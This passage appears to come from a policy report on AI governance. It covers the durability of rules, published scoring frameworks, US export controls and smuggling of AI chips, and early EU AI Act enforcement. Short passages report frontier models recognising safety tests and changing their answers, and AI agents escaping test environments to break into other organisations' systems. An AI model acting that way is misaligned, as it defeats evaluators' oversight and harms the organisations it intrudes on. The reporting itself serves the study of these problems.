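Company safety policies score 0 for durability. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), a study of six AI governance regimes, reports that outside observers thought Anthropic had weakened several commitments when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025, but that no external body could object or demand a justification. Executive orders score 1 because a president can revoke them without asking Congress, as President Trump did with President Biden's order on AI in January 2025.

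The EU AI Act scores 3, meaning it can be changed, but slowly. In 2026 the EU had to pass another regulation to postpone several of the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The United Nations Charter scores 4, because amending it requires the votes of two thirds of the General Assembly and ratification by two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

A treaty can be hard to amend but easy to leave. Any member of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can withdraw on 90 days' notice, and Rost cites North Korea's withdrawal in 2003. The treaty is very durable for the membership as a whole, but a government willing to give notice is bound by little more than its own policy. The reversibility score should therefore specify which party might want to leave.

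A rule's effects can be harder or easier to undo than the rule itself. A president could lift a ban on chip exports in an afternoon, but the factories that a rival built in response would still be there. A legislature might need years to repeal a law on warning labels, but the labels could disappear within a month of repeal. The mandate of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, is easier to undo than some of its work. Ministers created the institute without legislation in November 2023, then renamed it and narrowed its remit within 15 months. But it has published its testing software, Inspect, as open source, so others could keep using the software if the institute closed.

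This ranking does not score a rule's effects separately because they depend on what people do while the rule is in force, and readers cannot learn that from the rule's text. A note beside the durability score can record them.

### Is it good to be able to withdraw a rule?

The case for easy withdrawal rests on how little anyone knows about which AI rules work. Suppose that a rule would do 10 units of good a year if its designers are right and 10 units of harm if they are wrong. They have a 60% chance of being right, and a year is long enough to find out. If nobody can withdraw the rule for five years, its expected value is

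5 × (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10) = 10.

If the government can withdraw it after the first year, the harm lasts only a year, but the good can continue for all five:

(0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10) + 4 × 0.6 × 10 = 26.

Many scholars similarly argue that states use soft law with each other because they cannot foresee all the consequences of an agreement, and one that is not legally binding is supposed to be easier to adapt, renegotiate or abandon. Guzman (2003) summarises these arguments in *The Design of International Agreements* before disputing them, and quotes Charles Lipson's description of informal agreements as "willows not oaks".

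A rule deters companies less if they think it may not last. The €60 million expected sanction assumed that the rule would still exist when the regulator reached the case. If the company sees a 50% chance that a new government will scrap the rule first and drop any open cases, the expected sanction falls to €30 million, and a breach worth €40 million becomes profitable. Companies have even more reason to delay compliance when it requires a large investment, such as a secure data centre, that would be wasted if the rule disappeared.

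The figure of 26 therefore depends on full compliance. If both the good and the harm shrink in proportion to compliance, the value of a rule that the government can withdraw is 26 multiplied by the share of companies that comply. That exceeds the permanent rule's value of 10 until compliance falls below about 38%. On these numbers, the ability to withdraw the rule justifies losing a good deal of commitment, but the answer would be different if the designers were 95% sure they were right.

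Guzman also objects that an agreement both sides can easily break is worth less to both, because a government may like flexibility for itself but wants the other side to keep its promises. Such flexibility would help only if penalties were so severe that states kept agreements even when breaking them would be better for everyone. Guzman thinks that implausible, since international law has such weak sanctions. States that fear an unpredictable future can write a binding treaty with a short notice period or an escape clause that suspends their duties in a crisis.

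Why, then, do states so often choose weak agreements? Guzman's explanation is that punishment between states destroys value. When a company breaks a contract and pays damages, the other party receives the money, but when a state loses its reputation for keeping promises, nobody gains what it has lost. In his example, two countries each earn 5 if they keep an agreement and nothing if they break it. With a 50% chance of compliance, each can expect 2.5. They could add a tribunal, whose rulings would cost a country that breaks the agreement 2 in lost reputation. If the tribunal raises the chance of compliance to 60%, each country can expect

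0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.2,

so they are better off without it. If it raises compliance to 70%, they can expect 2.9 and should include it. The break-even point is about 64%. More enforcement is therefore not always worth having, even for parties that want the agreement to succeed.

This objection applies only partly to domestic law. A developer does not trade promises with the legislature, and the fine it pays goes to the treasury rather than being lost. But writing flexibility into a binding rule also works well here. South Korea's AI Basic Act puts developers' duties in a statute, while subordinate rules set the training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations that helps determine which models count as high-performance. Officials can revise an outdated threshold without giving developers much reason to hope that the duties will go away. For rules that demand long investments, this seems better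 than making the whole rule easy to withdraw, but a rule whose basic purpose is in doubt should be easier to abandon.

### How two published frameworks score AI governance

Prabhakar and colleagues score everything that a national government has adopted on AI up to a fixed date, including laws, strategies, budgets and guidance. Their framework has 25 criteria in five categories, which cover safety, feasibility, scope, individual rights and economic benefit. Each criterion breaks down into narrower questions, and an evaluator answers each question with a score from 1 to 5:

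1. The documents contain nothing on the subject.
2. They mention it vaguely.
3. They contain a concrete but incomplete provision.
4. They contain a clear provision.
5. They set out the provision in full, including who is responsible.

Evaluators have to cite the provision that supports each score. If the documents are unavailable or nobody can translate them reliably, they mark the item "not scorable" rather than giving it a 1. Two evaluators should score separately and measure their agreement before they discuss the scores.

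On the question of legal force, the EU and South Korean AI acts would each get 5, and Singapore's detailed but voluntary framework would get 2. By default, each category has equal weight, as does each criterion within a category and each question within a criterion. Legal force is one of four questions under enforceability, which is one of six criteria in its category, so its share of the total is

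1/5 × 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/120.

Raising Singapore's guidance from 2 to 5 would add only 0.025 points to its overall score. Prabhakar and colleagues advise reading the category results first and allow other weights if evaluators declare them in advance. They make no claim about outcomes, so a well-drafted law can score highly even if nobody enforces it.

Rost rates working arrangements on six dimensions from political theory, using evidence of how the arrangements have performed. Legitimacy is whether the people bound by decisions could accept the reasons for them, and accountability is whether an independent body can demand answers and impose consequences. Corrigibility is the power to correct or stop an AI system. Non-domination is the ability of affected people to contest decisions. Subsidiarity means placing authority at the lowest level that works, and resilience is the ability to cope when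 part of the system fails.

| Regime | Legitimacy | Accountability | Corrigibility | Non-domination | Subsidiarity | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sentencing software | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| US regulation of AI medical devices | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
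| International nuclear inspections | Adequate | Strong | Strained | Strained | Strong | Adequate |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
| Frontier developers' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained | Failing |

The medical device regulator does well largely because it can recall products. Rost rates voluntary commitments as only "strained" on corrigibility because developers can correct their own models, but concedes that a reviewer could reasonably rate them "failing". The "strained" rating is questionable because this dimension covers external mechanisms, and no outside body can make a developer withdraw a model under these commitments.

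One person made all 36 judgements, and Rost treats the patterns in them as hypotheses. Overall, the ratings get worse as the AI becomes more capable, but the regimes for the most capable systems are also new or voluntary, so six cases cannot show which of these explains the worse ratings.

The 0 to 4 scales can use Prabhakar and colleagues' rules for evidence, which require citing a provision, dating the score and keeping "unknown" separate from zero. But their framework needs only documents, whereas scoring enforcement and reach also requires evidence of how often officials punish breaches and how many companies evade the rule. That evidence is much scarcer, so scorers will have to mark more scores "unknown" or give a range.

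### What the three criteria leave out

Of the factors these three criteria leave out, ease of verification is the most likely to overturn a judgement. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but Rost points out that tests can show that an AI model has a dangerous capability and cannot show that it lacks one. Rost also cites research in which frontier models recognised safety tests with nearly 80% accuracy and changed their answers. A regulator with the power to inspect and fine might score 3 for enforcement and still be unable to tell whether a model is safe, while a weaker agency that only has to count chips could detect more breaches. When two mechanisms have similar scores but one depends on testing models and the other on counting hardware, ease of verification should decide which ranks higher.

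Speed also matters, because a statute that takes effect in two years could score high on all three criteria and still do nothing about an attack next month. Agreements without legal force need no formal ratification, as Guzman notes, so governments can put them into effect sooner. In January 2026, Singapore issued guidance on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. For a new danger, early guidance that half of companies follow may do more good than a law still in committee.

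Precision matters more when companies are willing to comply but don't know how. Prabhakar and colleagues observe that Singaporean guidance can describe a practice more clearly than a broadly worded statute, so it may change these companies' behaviour more, despite its lower enforcement score.

Legitimacy affects compliance if Tyler is right that people obey authorities they respect. Two rules with the same penalties would then be judged differently if companies accepted one regulator's right to decide but saw the other regulator as a tool of their competitors. Legitimacy also matters for its own sake, since a secretive agency could be effective without deserving citizens' acceptance.

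When the next step up the scale is expensive, its cost may outweigh its benefit. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, explains that in Becker's model both crime and the fight against it are costly, so the best policy tolerates some crime. A government that could move a rule from 3 to 4 on enforcement by hiring 500 inspectors should weigh their salaries and the burden on inspected firms against the harm that the extra compliance would prevent. The inspectors would probably be a waste of money for a rule about chatbot labels, but they might be well worth the cost for a rule about models that could help someone build a biological weapon.

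## Export controls on AI chips

Export controls on AI chips rely on the chokepoint formed by Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which leaves buyers few alternatives. A Chinese developer that can't buy from Nvidia could try AMD, but AMD is also an American company that relies on TSMC.

### Control of a hub

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that global networks tend to grow unevenly, so much of their traffic passes through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut an adversary out (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their two cases is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for cross-border payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist finance. In 2012, American and European pressure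 led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

To do this, a state needs legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions suited to the job. Farrell and Newman's other case, the internet, shows why the institutions matter. Many of the hubs were American companies, and American intelligence agencies collected enormous amounts of data from them. But Washington had no comparable institutions for cutting adversaries off, so it could use the hubs as a panopticon but not as a chokepoint.

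The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security write licensing rules for exports, including chips, and the Bureau can call on licensing officers, investigators and prosecutors. Jurisdiction is a harder problem because TSMC and ASML are foreign companies. The United States has persuaded allies to adopt their own restrictions, including Dutch and Japanese limits on chipmaking equipment, and has extended its own law to cover goods made abroad.

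### One shipment through the licence process

Suppose an American server maker wants to sell servers containing 1,000 Nvidia H200 chips to an online retailer in Shanghai. TSMC made the chips in Taiwan.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a seller first has to establish whether its goods are subject to those regulations, the American rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* explains that the regulations cover American goods, anything shipped from the United States, and some foreign goods produced with American technology or equipment. They also cover foreign goods with enough American content, generally 25%, or 10% for sanctioned destinations.

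That last route is the foreign direct product rule, which can cover goods with no American content, according to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*. TSMC uses American software and production tools, so a chip shipped from Taiwan to China can need the US government's permission even if it never passes through the United States. If a foreign company builds the chip into a foreign server, the server needs permission too.

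Foreign companies take the rule seriously. In June 2026 the German manufacturer Bosch, which had reported itself, agreed to pay $36 million for sending Huawei about $72 million worth of foreign-made sensors and car software without a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates*.

Next, the seller classifies the chip. The Bureau measures processing power with a figure called total processing performance, or TPP:

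TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation.

An H200 can carry out about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its total processing performance (TPP) is that number of trillions multiplied by the bit length, so 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. Exporting a data-centre chip to China requires a licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more. An order of 1,000 H200s has a combined TPP of about 15.8 million.

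The seller then applies through the Bureau's online system. The application must state the total TPP and include a purchase order, and the Bureau will generally license no more than the quantity ordered, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy also review applications and can object to a sale that Commerce favours.

Since January 2026, a rule published in the Federal Register has required sellers applying to export H200 chips to show that the exports will not make American customers wait longer for their own chips or divert factory capacity from them. All exporters' combined shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the number of H200s that American customers have received. This cap rises only when Americans buy more H200s, and American developers are moving to newer chips.

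The Shanghai retailer must also screen anyone who uses the servers remotely, and the application must describe how it will guard the servers. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips before shipment, though it may test a sample from each batch, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Chips bound from Taiwan to Shanghai therefore have to pass through America. Washington raised its tariffs on chips of this class at the same time (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

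If the servers ship, the Bureau knows who bought them, how many there are and where they should be. This is an example of the panopticon effect, although the system was designed mainly as a chokepoint to restrict access.

### How the rules changed from 2022 to 2026

The first broad rule, of 7 October 2022, covered advanced chips, computers containing them, and supplies for supercomputers and chip factories, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip needed a licence if it was fast at both processing data and exchanging it with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers versions of its best products that exchanged data more slowly.

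In October 2023 the Bureau replaced the connection test with one based on performance density, roughly a chip's processing power per square millimetre, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Sellers of chips just under the limit now had to notify the Bureau before selling them. The Bureau had also seen Chinese companies obtain restricted goods through third countries, so it extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

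Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit within the US export limits. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's processing power, and China imported almost $18 billion worth of them before the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The US government lifted that restriction in July.

The AI Diffusion Rule went much further than these repairs. The Bureau of Industry and Security published it as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency. It sorted more than 100 countries into tiers, limited how many chips many of them could buy, and added a control on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. Nvidia and AMD objected that buyers might turn to China. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported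 that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told senators that the United States had used the rule to warn 120 countries that they couldn't necessarily count on American AI. The European Commission also disliked the rule.

Companies were due to start complying with the Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. On 13 May the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and tell its enforcement officials to ignore it in the meantime, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The announcement alone disabled an ambitious chip control, but the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, so exporters had to work out which parts of the regulations still applied. As late as 31 May 2026, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) explained that exporters still needed licences to supply Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in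 the world, because that requirement predated the Diffusion Rule.

In February 2026 the Commerce Department circulated a draft replacement rule. It would have given quick approval to orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Clusters of 200,000 or more would have required talks between governments, and their operators would also have had to invest in American data centres. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reported that the draft disappeared from the government's tracking system in March.

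The H200 rule moved faster, taking effect on 15 January 2026, 38 days after President Trump announced the policy on 8 December 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that officials would refuse H200 sales with a review of each application on its merits.

The basic requirement to get a licence before sending the most powerful chips to China has lasted since October 2022, under two presidents who disagreed on most other issues. The January rule made approval easier, but exporters must still apply. Other parts of the chip controls are flimsier, especially those that restrict wealthy, friendly countries. An exporter in 2022 could have correctly predicted that some American licence requirement for China would remain in 2026, but could not have predicted its terms.

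### The November 2026 rule on remote access

By the mid-2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips. The likely reason, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), is that Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the best chips but could apparently rent time on them in a neighbouring country.

The Bureau released a rule against this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, which means that companies have to comply while the Bureau collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. Exporters need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre, in any country, that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. At 15,800 per chip,

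12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760,

which agrees with the press's figure of about 750 H100s. The Diffusion Rule would have let a company export more than twice that amount as a small order without a licence, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It is also less than a twentieth of 1% of the capacity that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Almost any serious attempt to train a large model would exceed it.

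The limit applies to data centres that work as a single pool, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading a Chinese customer across several sites. An operator that bought its chips before it had the Chinese customer is also covered, because the Bureau treats starting to provide computing above the limit as a new transfer that needs authorisation. WilmerHale notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the hardware, and that American-owned data centres abroad get no exception. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November, or until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

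Exporters have to find out what checks a foreign data centre runs on its customers and who owns or controls those customers. If the data centre refuses to tell an exporter, the Bureau will presume that the exporter knew about the forbidden use. This deals with an old weakness in rules that depend on what sellers know, which is that sellers benefit from not asking. The Bureau exempts systems used only to rank or recommend products and content, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

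The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned and the supplier reports each month what it shipped, to whom and how powerful the chips were. The Secretary of Commerce may add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

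Lawyers disagree about whether the UAE belongs on the list. WilmerHale and the National Law Review (2026) count five countries, while Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a separate requirement for the UAE, with an exception for approved entities. The disagreement probably stems from a July 2026 rule change, when the Commerce Department moved the UAE out of the country group that had brought it under the 2023 licence requirement. The department approved only the Emirati government and certain companies to receive AI chips without a licence. The November provision would then keep everyone else in the UAE under the old requirement, and law firms counting only new countries would leave the UAE out.

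The same rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and its control on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security presents the repeal as a formality after the May 2025 announcement.

The Bureau's power to regulate rented computing is less certain. It used to advise companies that providing computing capacity isn't exporting, since the customer receives no goods, software or technology. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it authority over cloud services, but Congress hasn't passed the bill. WilmerHale thinks it's unclear whether existing law supports the whole rule, and points to the Bureau's unusual statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting, a sign of disagreement inside the government. In Farrell and Newman's terms, Washington clearly has the hub, but its domestic institutions may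 not be suited to using it this way.

The Bureau also maintains that one version of the practice has been illegal since October 2023, when exporters began needing a licence to send chips anywhere "for an entity" with headquarters in China. It says the phrase has always covered a Chinese company that rents more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it advises exporters who read the phrase more narrowly to report themselves. That narrower reading was common, and companies that relied on it have some grounds for complaint. As recently as April 2026, Epoch AI described overseas cloud computing for Chinese customers as generally permitted, subject to some limits.

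### Investigations and penalties

The US government has cited six investigations into illegal chip exports, involving 17 defendants in total. In the largest indictment so far, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. They explicitly allege that servers reached China for only $510 million of that total, in April and May 2025. Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations.

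The Bureau also imposes fines without a criminal trial. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million for shipping machines worth $126 million to a blacklisted Chinese company through South Korea. The fine was the maximum allowed, twice the value of the goods. In July 2025 Cadence, which sells chip design software, agreed to pay $95 million over sales to a Chinese military university.

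Both penalties were large, but they came late, and neither case concerned AI chips. Applied Materials made its shipments in 2021 and 2022, and Cadence's violations ran from 2015 to 2020. A penalty five years later may deter the next exporter, but it does not undo any models or weapons the buyer has developed in the meantime.

For smugglers, the arithmetic is less discouraging than the headlines suggest. Epoch AI reports that restricted chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which leaves a margin of 50% to 100% of what the smuggler paid, before expenses. Against a fine of twice the purchase price, the chance of punishment at which smuggling stops paying is

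0.5 / 2 = 25% at the lower margin, and 1 / 2 = 50% at the higher one.

Epoch assumes in its central case that investigators and reporters detect about a quarter of diverted computing power, and a detected smuggler may still avoid punishment. Fines alone would therefore deter few people. Criminal cases add seizure of the goods and up to 20 years in prison, which is a stronger deterrent for anyone within reach of an American court. These penalties deter a broker in Shenzhen less, because Chinese law allows people to sell these chips.

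The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to establish a breach. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000. Bloomberg reported the gap of some 50,000, but the gap doesn't show where the chips went, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. The Vanguard USA reported that by mid-November 2026 the US government had wanted to put Megaspeed on a restricted list. Nvidia's count did not settle the dispute, although advocates of governing compute are right that inspectors can count chips.

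### How many chips get through

Epoch's report is the most careful public attempt to measure smuggling. It estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The researchers first collected allegations that chips had left the legal supply chain, drawn from indictments and press investigations and totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They then adjusted for claims that might be false, chips that might never have arrived, and smuggling that nobody had noticed. Their median estimate after these adjustments was about 530,000.

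The other approach used evidence from inside China, where reporters had found dozens of dealers advertising restricted chips. The researchers multiplied a range for the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by a range for each dealer's annual sales (204 to 12,000 chips), then added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. The resulting median was about 700,000 chips. To combine the two estimates, they drew thousands of random values from each distribution and took weighted averages.

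Epoch says that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents would be about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies a legal and domestic supply of about 1.2 million. At the low end, the smuggled share of China's total is therefore 290,000 / (1,200,000 + 290,000), or 19%. The other two shares are calculated the same way.

| Estimate | Smuggled (H100-equivalents) | Legal and domestic supply | Smuggled share of China's total |
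|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 290,000 | 1.2 million | 19% |
| Median | 660,000 | 1.2 million | 35% |
| High end | 1.6 million | 1.2 million | 57% |

Smuggling thus accounts for between a fifth and well over half of the computing power inside China, and there are reasons to think the range should be wider. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up almost 90% of the alleged diversions. Averaging the two approaches also narrows the range, as Epoch acknowledges, and this is justified only to the extent that the errors in one are independent of the errors in the other.

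Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the 2024 total at 140,000 chips, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were fully independent, since ChinaTalk's started from the think tank's and Epoch used part of the think tank's method.

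### Have the controls held China back?

The best evidence that export controls have limited China's AI computing power is how far the country lags behind. Epoch puts 660,000 H100-equivalents at roughly 3% of the world's AI computing power, which implies a total of about 22 million. China's 1.86 million, including smuggled chips, would be about 8% of that, and only slightly more than Epoch's median estimate of 1.7 million for OpenAI alone. China's figure excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, but the gap is still very large for the world's second-largest economy.

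Chinese factories have not come close to filling the gap left by export controls. Legal imports and domestic production had given China about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If about 220,000 of those were imported H20s, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers had together produced less than a million, under 5% of the world's stock. The true figure must be lower, because China legally imported other chips too. Nvidia supplied most of the rest of the world's stock.

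The gap may have several causes, however, and American companies would have outspent Chinese ones even without the controls. Prices are better evidence that the controls matter. Buyers have paid smugglers up to double the normal price for chips without a warranty, which they would not do if the same chips were freely available. When the US government allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, demand on the grey market appeared to fall, as one would expect if the restriction had been pushing buyers there.

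Opponents accept much of this and reply that it won't last. Every chip that Nvidia can't sell in China is a customer for Huawei, whose engineers improve with each generation. An invented example shows when this objection would be right. Without controls, a country imports 100 units of computing power a year and makes 20, and its own output grows by 20% a year. With controls, it gets only 30 units from abroad, but domestic output grows by 60%. Its supply is much lower in the first year, at 50 units against 120. By the fifth year it is higher:

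30 + 20 × 1.6⁴ ≈ 161, against 100 + 20 × 1.2⁴ ≈ 141.

If domestic output grew by 40% instead, the controls would remain effective until the seventh year. The example makes the objection look stronger than it is by holding imports constant, but it shows that the two sides disagree about how fast Chinese factories can grow and how much of that growth the controls cause.

China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the first broad chip rule, so it would have been building an industry anyway. Its factories also need foreign machines, which the United States restricts separately. In August 2025 the Bureau ended an exemption for foreign-owned chip factories in China and said it would license equipment to keep them running but not to expand or upgrade them. A ban on chips increases demand for Huawei's products, but a ban on machines limits how many Huawei can supply,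 so the objection is much stronger against chip controls alone than against the two together. On present evidence, the controls have considerably reduced the computing power available to China, and substitution has not made up for the loss. It is not known whether it will by 2030.

The H200 complicates both arguments. Chinese developers wanted to buy it when licences became available, which fits the claim that they were short of chips, but sales were weak. American conditions made each sale slow and uncertain, and Beijing held back purchases, as it had done with the H20 in 2025 soon after Washington allowed sales again. Beijing's most likely motive is to guarantee a market for Chinese chipmakers and avoid depending on a supplier that an American president can cut off. If so, the earlier controls helped cause the weak sales, and Chinese developers who would have preferred Nvidia's chips are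 constrained by their own government's policy as well as America's.

### What repeal would and wouldn't undo

If President Trump had abolished every chip control in December 2026, China's chip shortage would have been the easiest effect to reverse, at least on the American side. Nvidia could have resumed shipments within months, and smugglers' margins would have collapsed. Chinese developers could not have regained the time they lost by postponing training runs in 2024 and 2025, but that delay would have mattered less with each new generation of models.

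Even after a repeal, Huawei would have kept its factories, its customers and the software that those customers have adapted to its chips. Beijing would presumably have kept its import restrictions too. The closest tests of repeal are the H20 and H200, and in both cases trade failed to recover when Washington loosened its rules. This evidence is limited, because there are only two cases and both involve the same seller and the same wary buyer. Other countries' loss of trust might also persist. Governments that were in the Diffusion Rule's lower tiers in early 2025 know that a future president could put them back there, even though Washington never enforced the rule.

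The executive can withdraw export controls alone and overnight, because Congress exempted these rules from the usual duty to consult the public first, but their effects on the Chinese chip industry may last for decades. Those lasting effects work against the controls' purpose, which gives the US government a good reason to avoid imposing a control that it expects to abandon.

Enforcement is strong by the standards of AI governance, with criminal charges, fines at the legal maximum and foreign companies that report their own breaches. But it is uneven across provisions. The agency that fined Applied Materials $252 million also told its staff to ignore the Diffusion Rule, and nobody yet knows how it will treat data centres that miss the February deadline. Reach is the weakest of the three. The rules cover nearly every advanced chip made outside China, but by Epoch's median estimate more than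 a third of the computing power inside China arrived despite them, and a growing share comes from Chinese factories that they don't cover. Enforcing the remote-access rule would extend the controls to chips that Chinese companies use abroad, but enforcement depends on data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere telling the truth about their customers. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which should help.

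These controls address how much computing power a rival can get. Officials reviewing the Shanghai order would want to know who will use the servers and whether the Chinese military could benefit. They have no reason to ask whether an American developer with a hundred times as many chips tests its models before release. The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights came closest to binding such developers, but it would have restricted only where they could send their models.

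## Statutes and the powers they give regulators

A statute can make an American developer test a model before releasing it at home, which an export licence can't do. The EU AI Act imposes such duties on companies anywhere in the world that offer general-purpose models in Europe, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

### From a request for information to a fine

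The Act's rules on general-purpose models bind the provider, normally the company that developed the model and offers it in the EU. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission, and can try to show that the model does not pose such a risk.

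Providers of systemic-risk models must document their work and respect copyright, and they must also run adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. A developer that publishes its model's weights is exempt from some of the paperwork, but Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that this exemption does not extend to systemic-risk models. According to EUbusiness, providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into line. A company may therefore have to meet these duties for its newest model before it has to meet them for an older one.

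If the Commission suspects that a provider skipped the adversarial tests, its AI Office, which supervises such providers, can start with an informal "structured dialogue". Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the Commission can then demand the provider's documentation and anything else it needs to judge compliance. It must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers.

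If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of national representatives. The Office can appoint independent experts and ask for the source code or access through an API, an interface that lets outside software query the model. It can also evaluate a systemic-risk model even if it doesn't suspect a breach, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

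Under *Article 93*, the Commission can tell a provider to meet its basic duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission may make the offer binding and close the case.

Fines back up every stage after the informal talks. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds information, refuses access to a model or ignores an order, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The maximum is the higher of 3% of worldwide turnover and €15 million, which are equal at a turnover of

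€15 million / 0.03 = €500 million.

A company with a turnover of €50 million could therefore lose 30% of it, whereas one with a turnover above €500 million could lose at most 3%.

### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission has used only the first of these powers. Mätzler notes that the requests of 24 August were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. That must be too late, because Borak (2026) reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

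Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned security, testing by outside experts and the monitoring of models after release, and the Commission did not name its recipients. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

That second set is evidence of what the statute had changed. The duty to publish a summary had been in force for a year without penalties, and more than 30 companies had apparently ignored it. Some may have had only older models, which are still in their grace period. If many of the others publish summaries in 2027, that would be one of the first measurable effects of enforcement.

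In October, some outlets reported that the European Commission had opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic over a series of incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. But the requests described in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* covered security, external evaluation and monitoring, as the August requests had, so they were probably the same ones.

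On 6 November, the AI Office sent both companies further questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since (Diário de Notícias, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*). The companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires. Yet Virkkunen admitted that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

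By early December 2026, the Commission had not fined any model provider, announced an evaluation, or ordered a company to take a model off the market.

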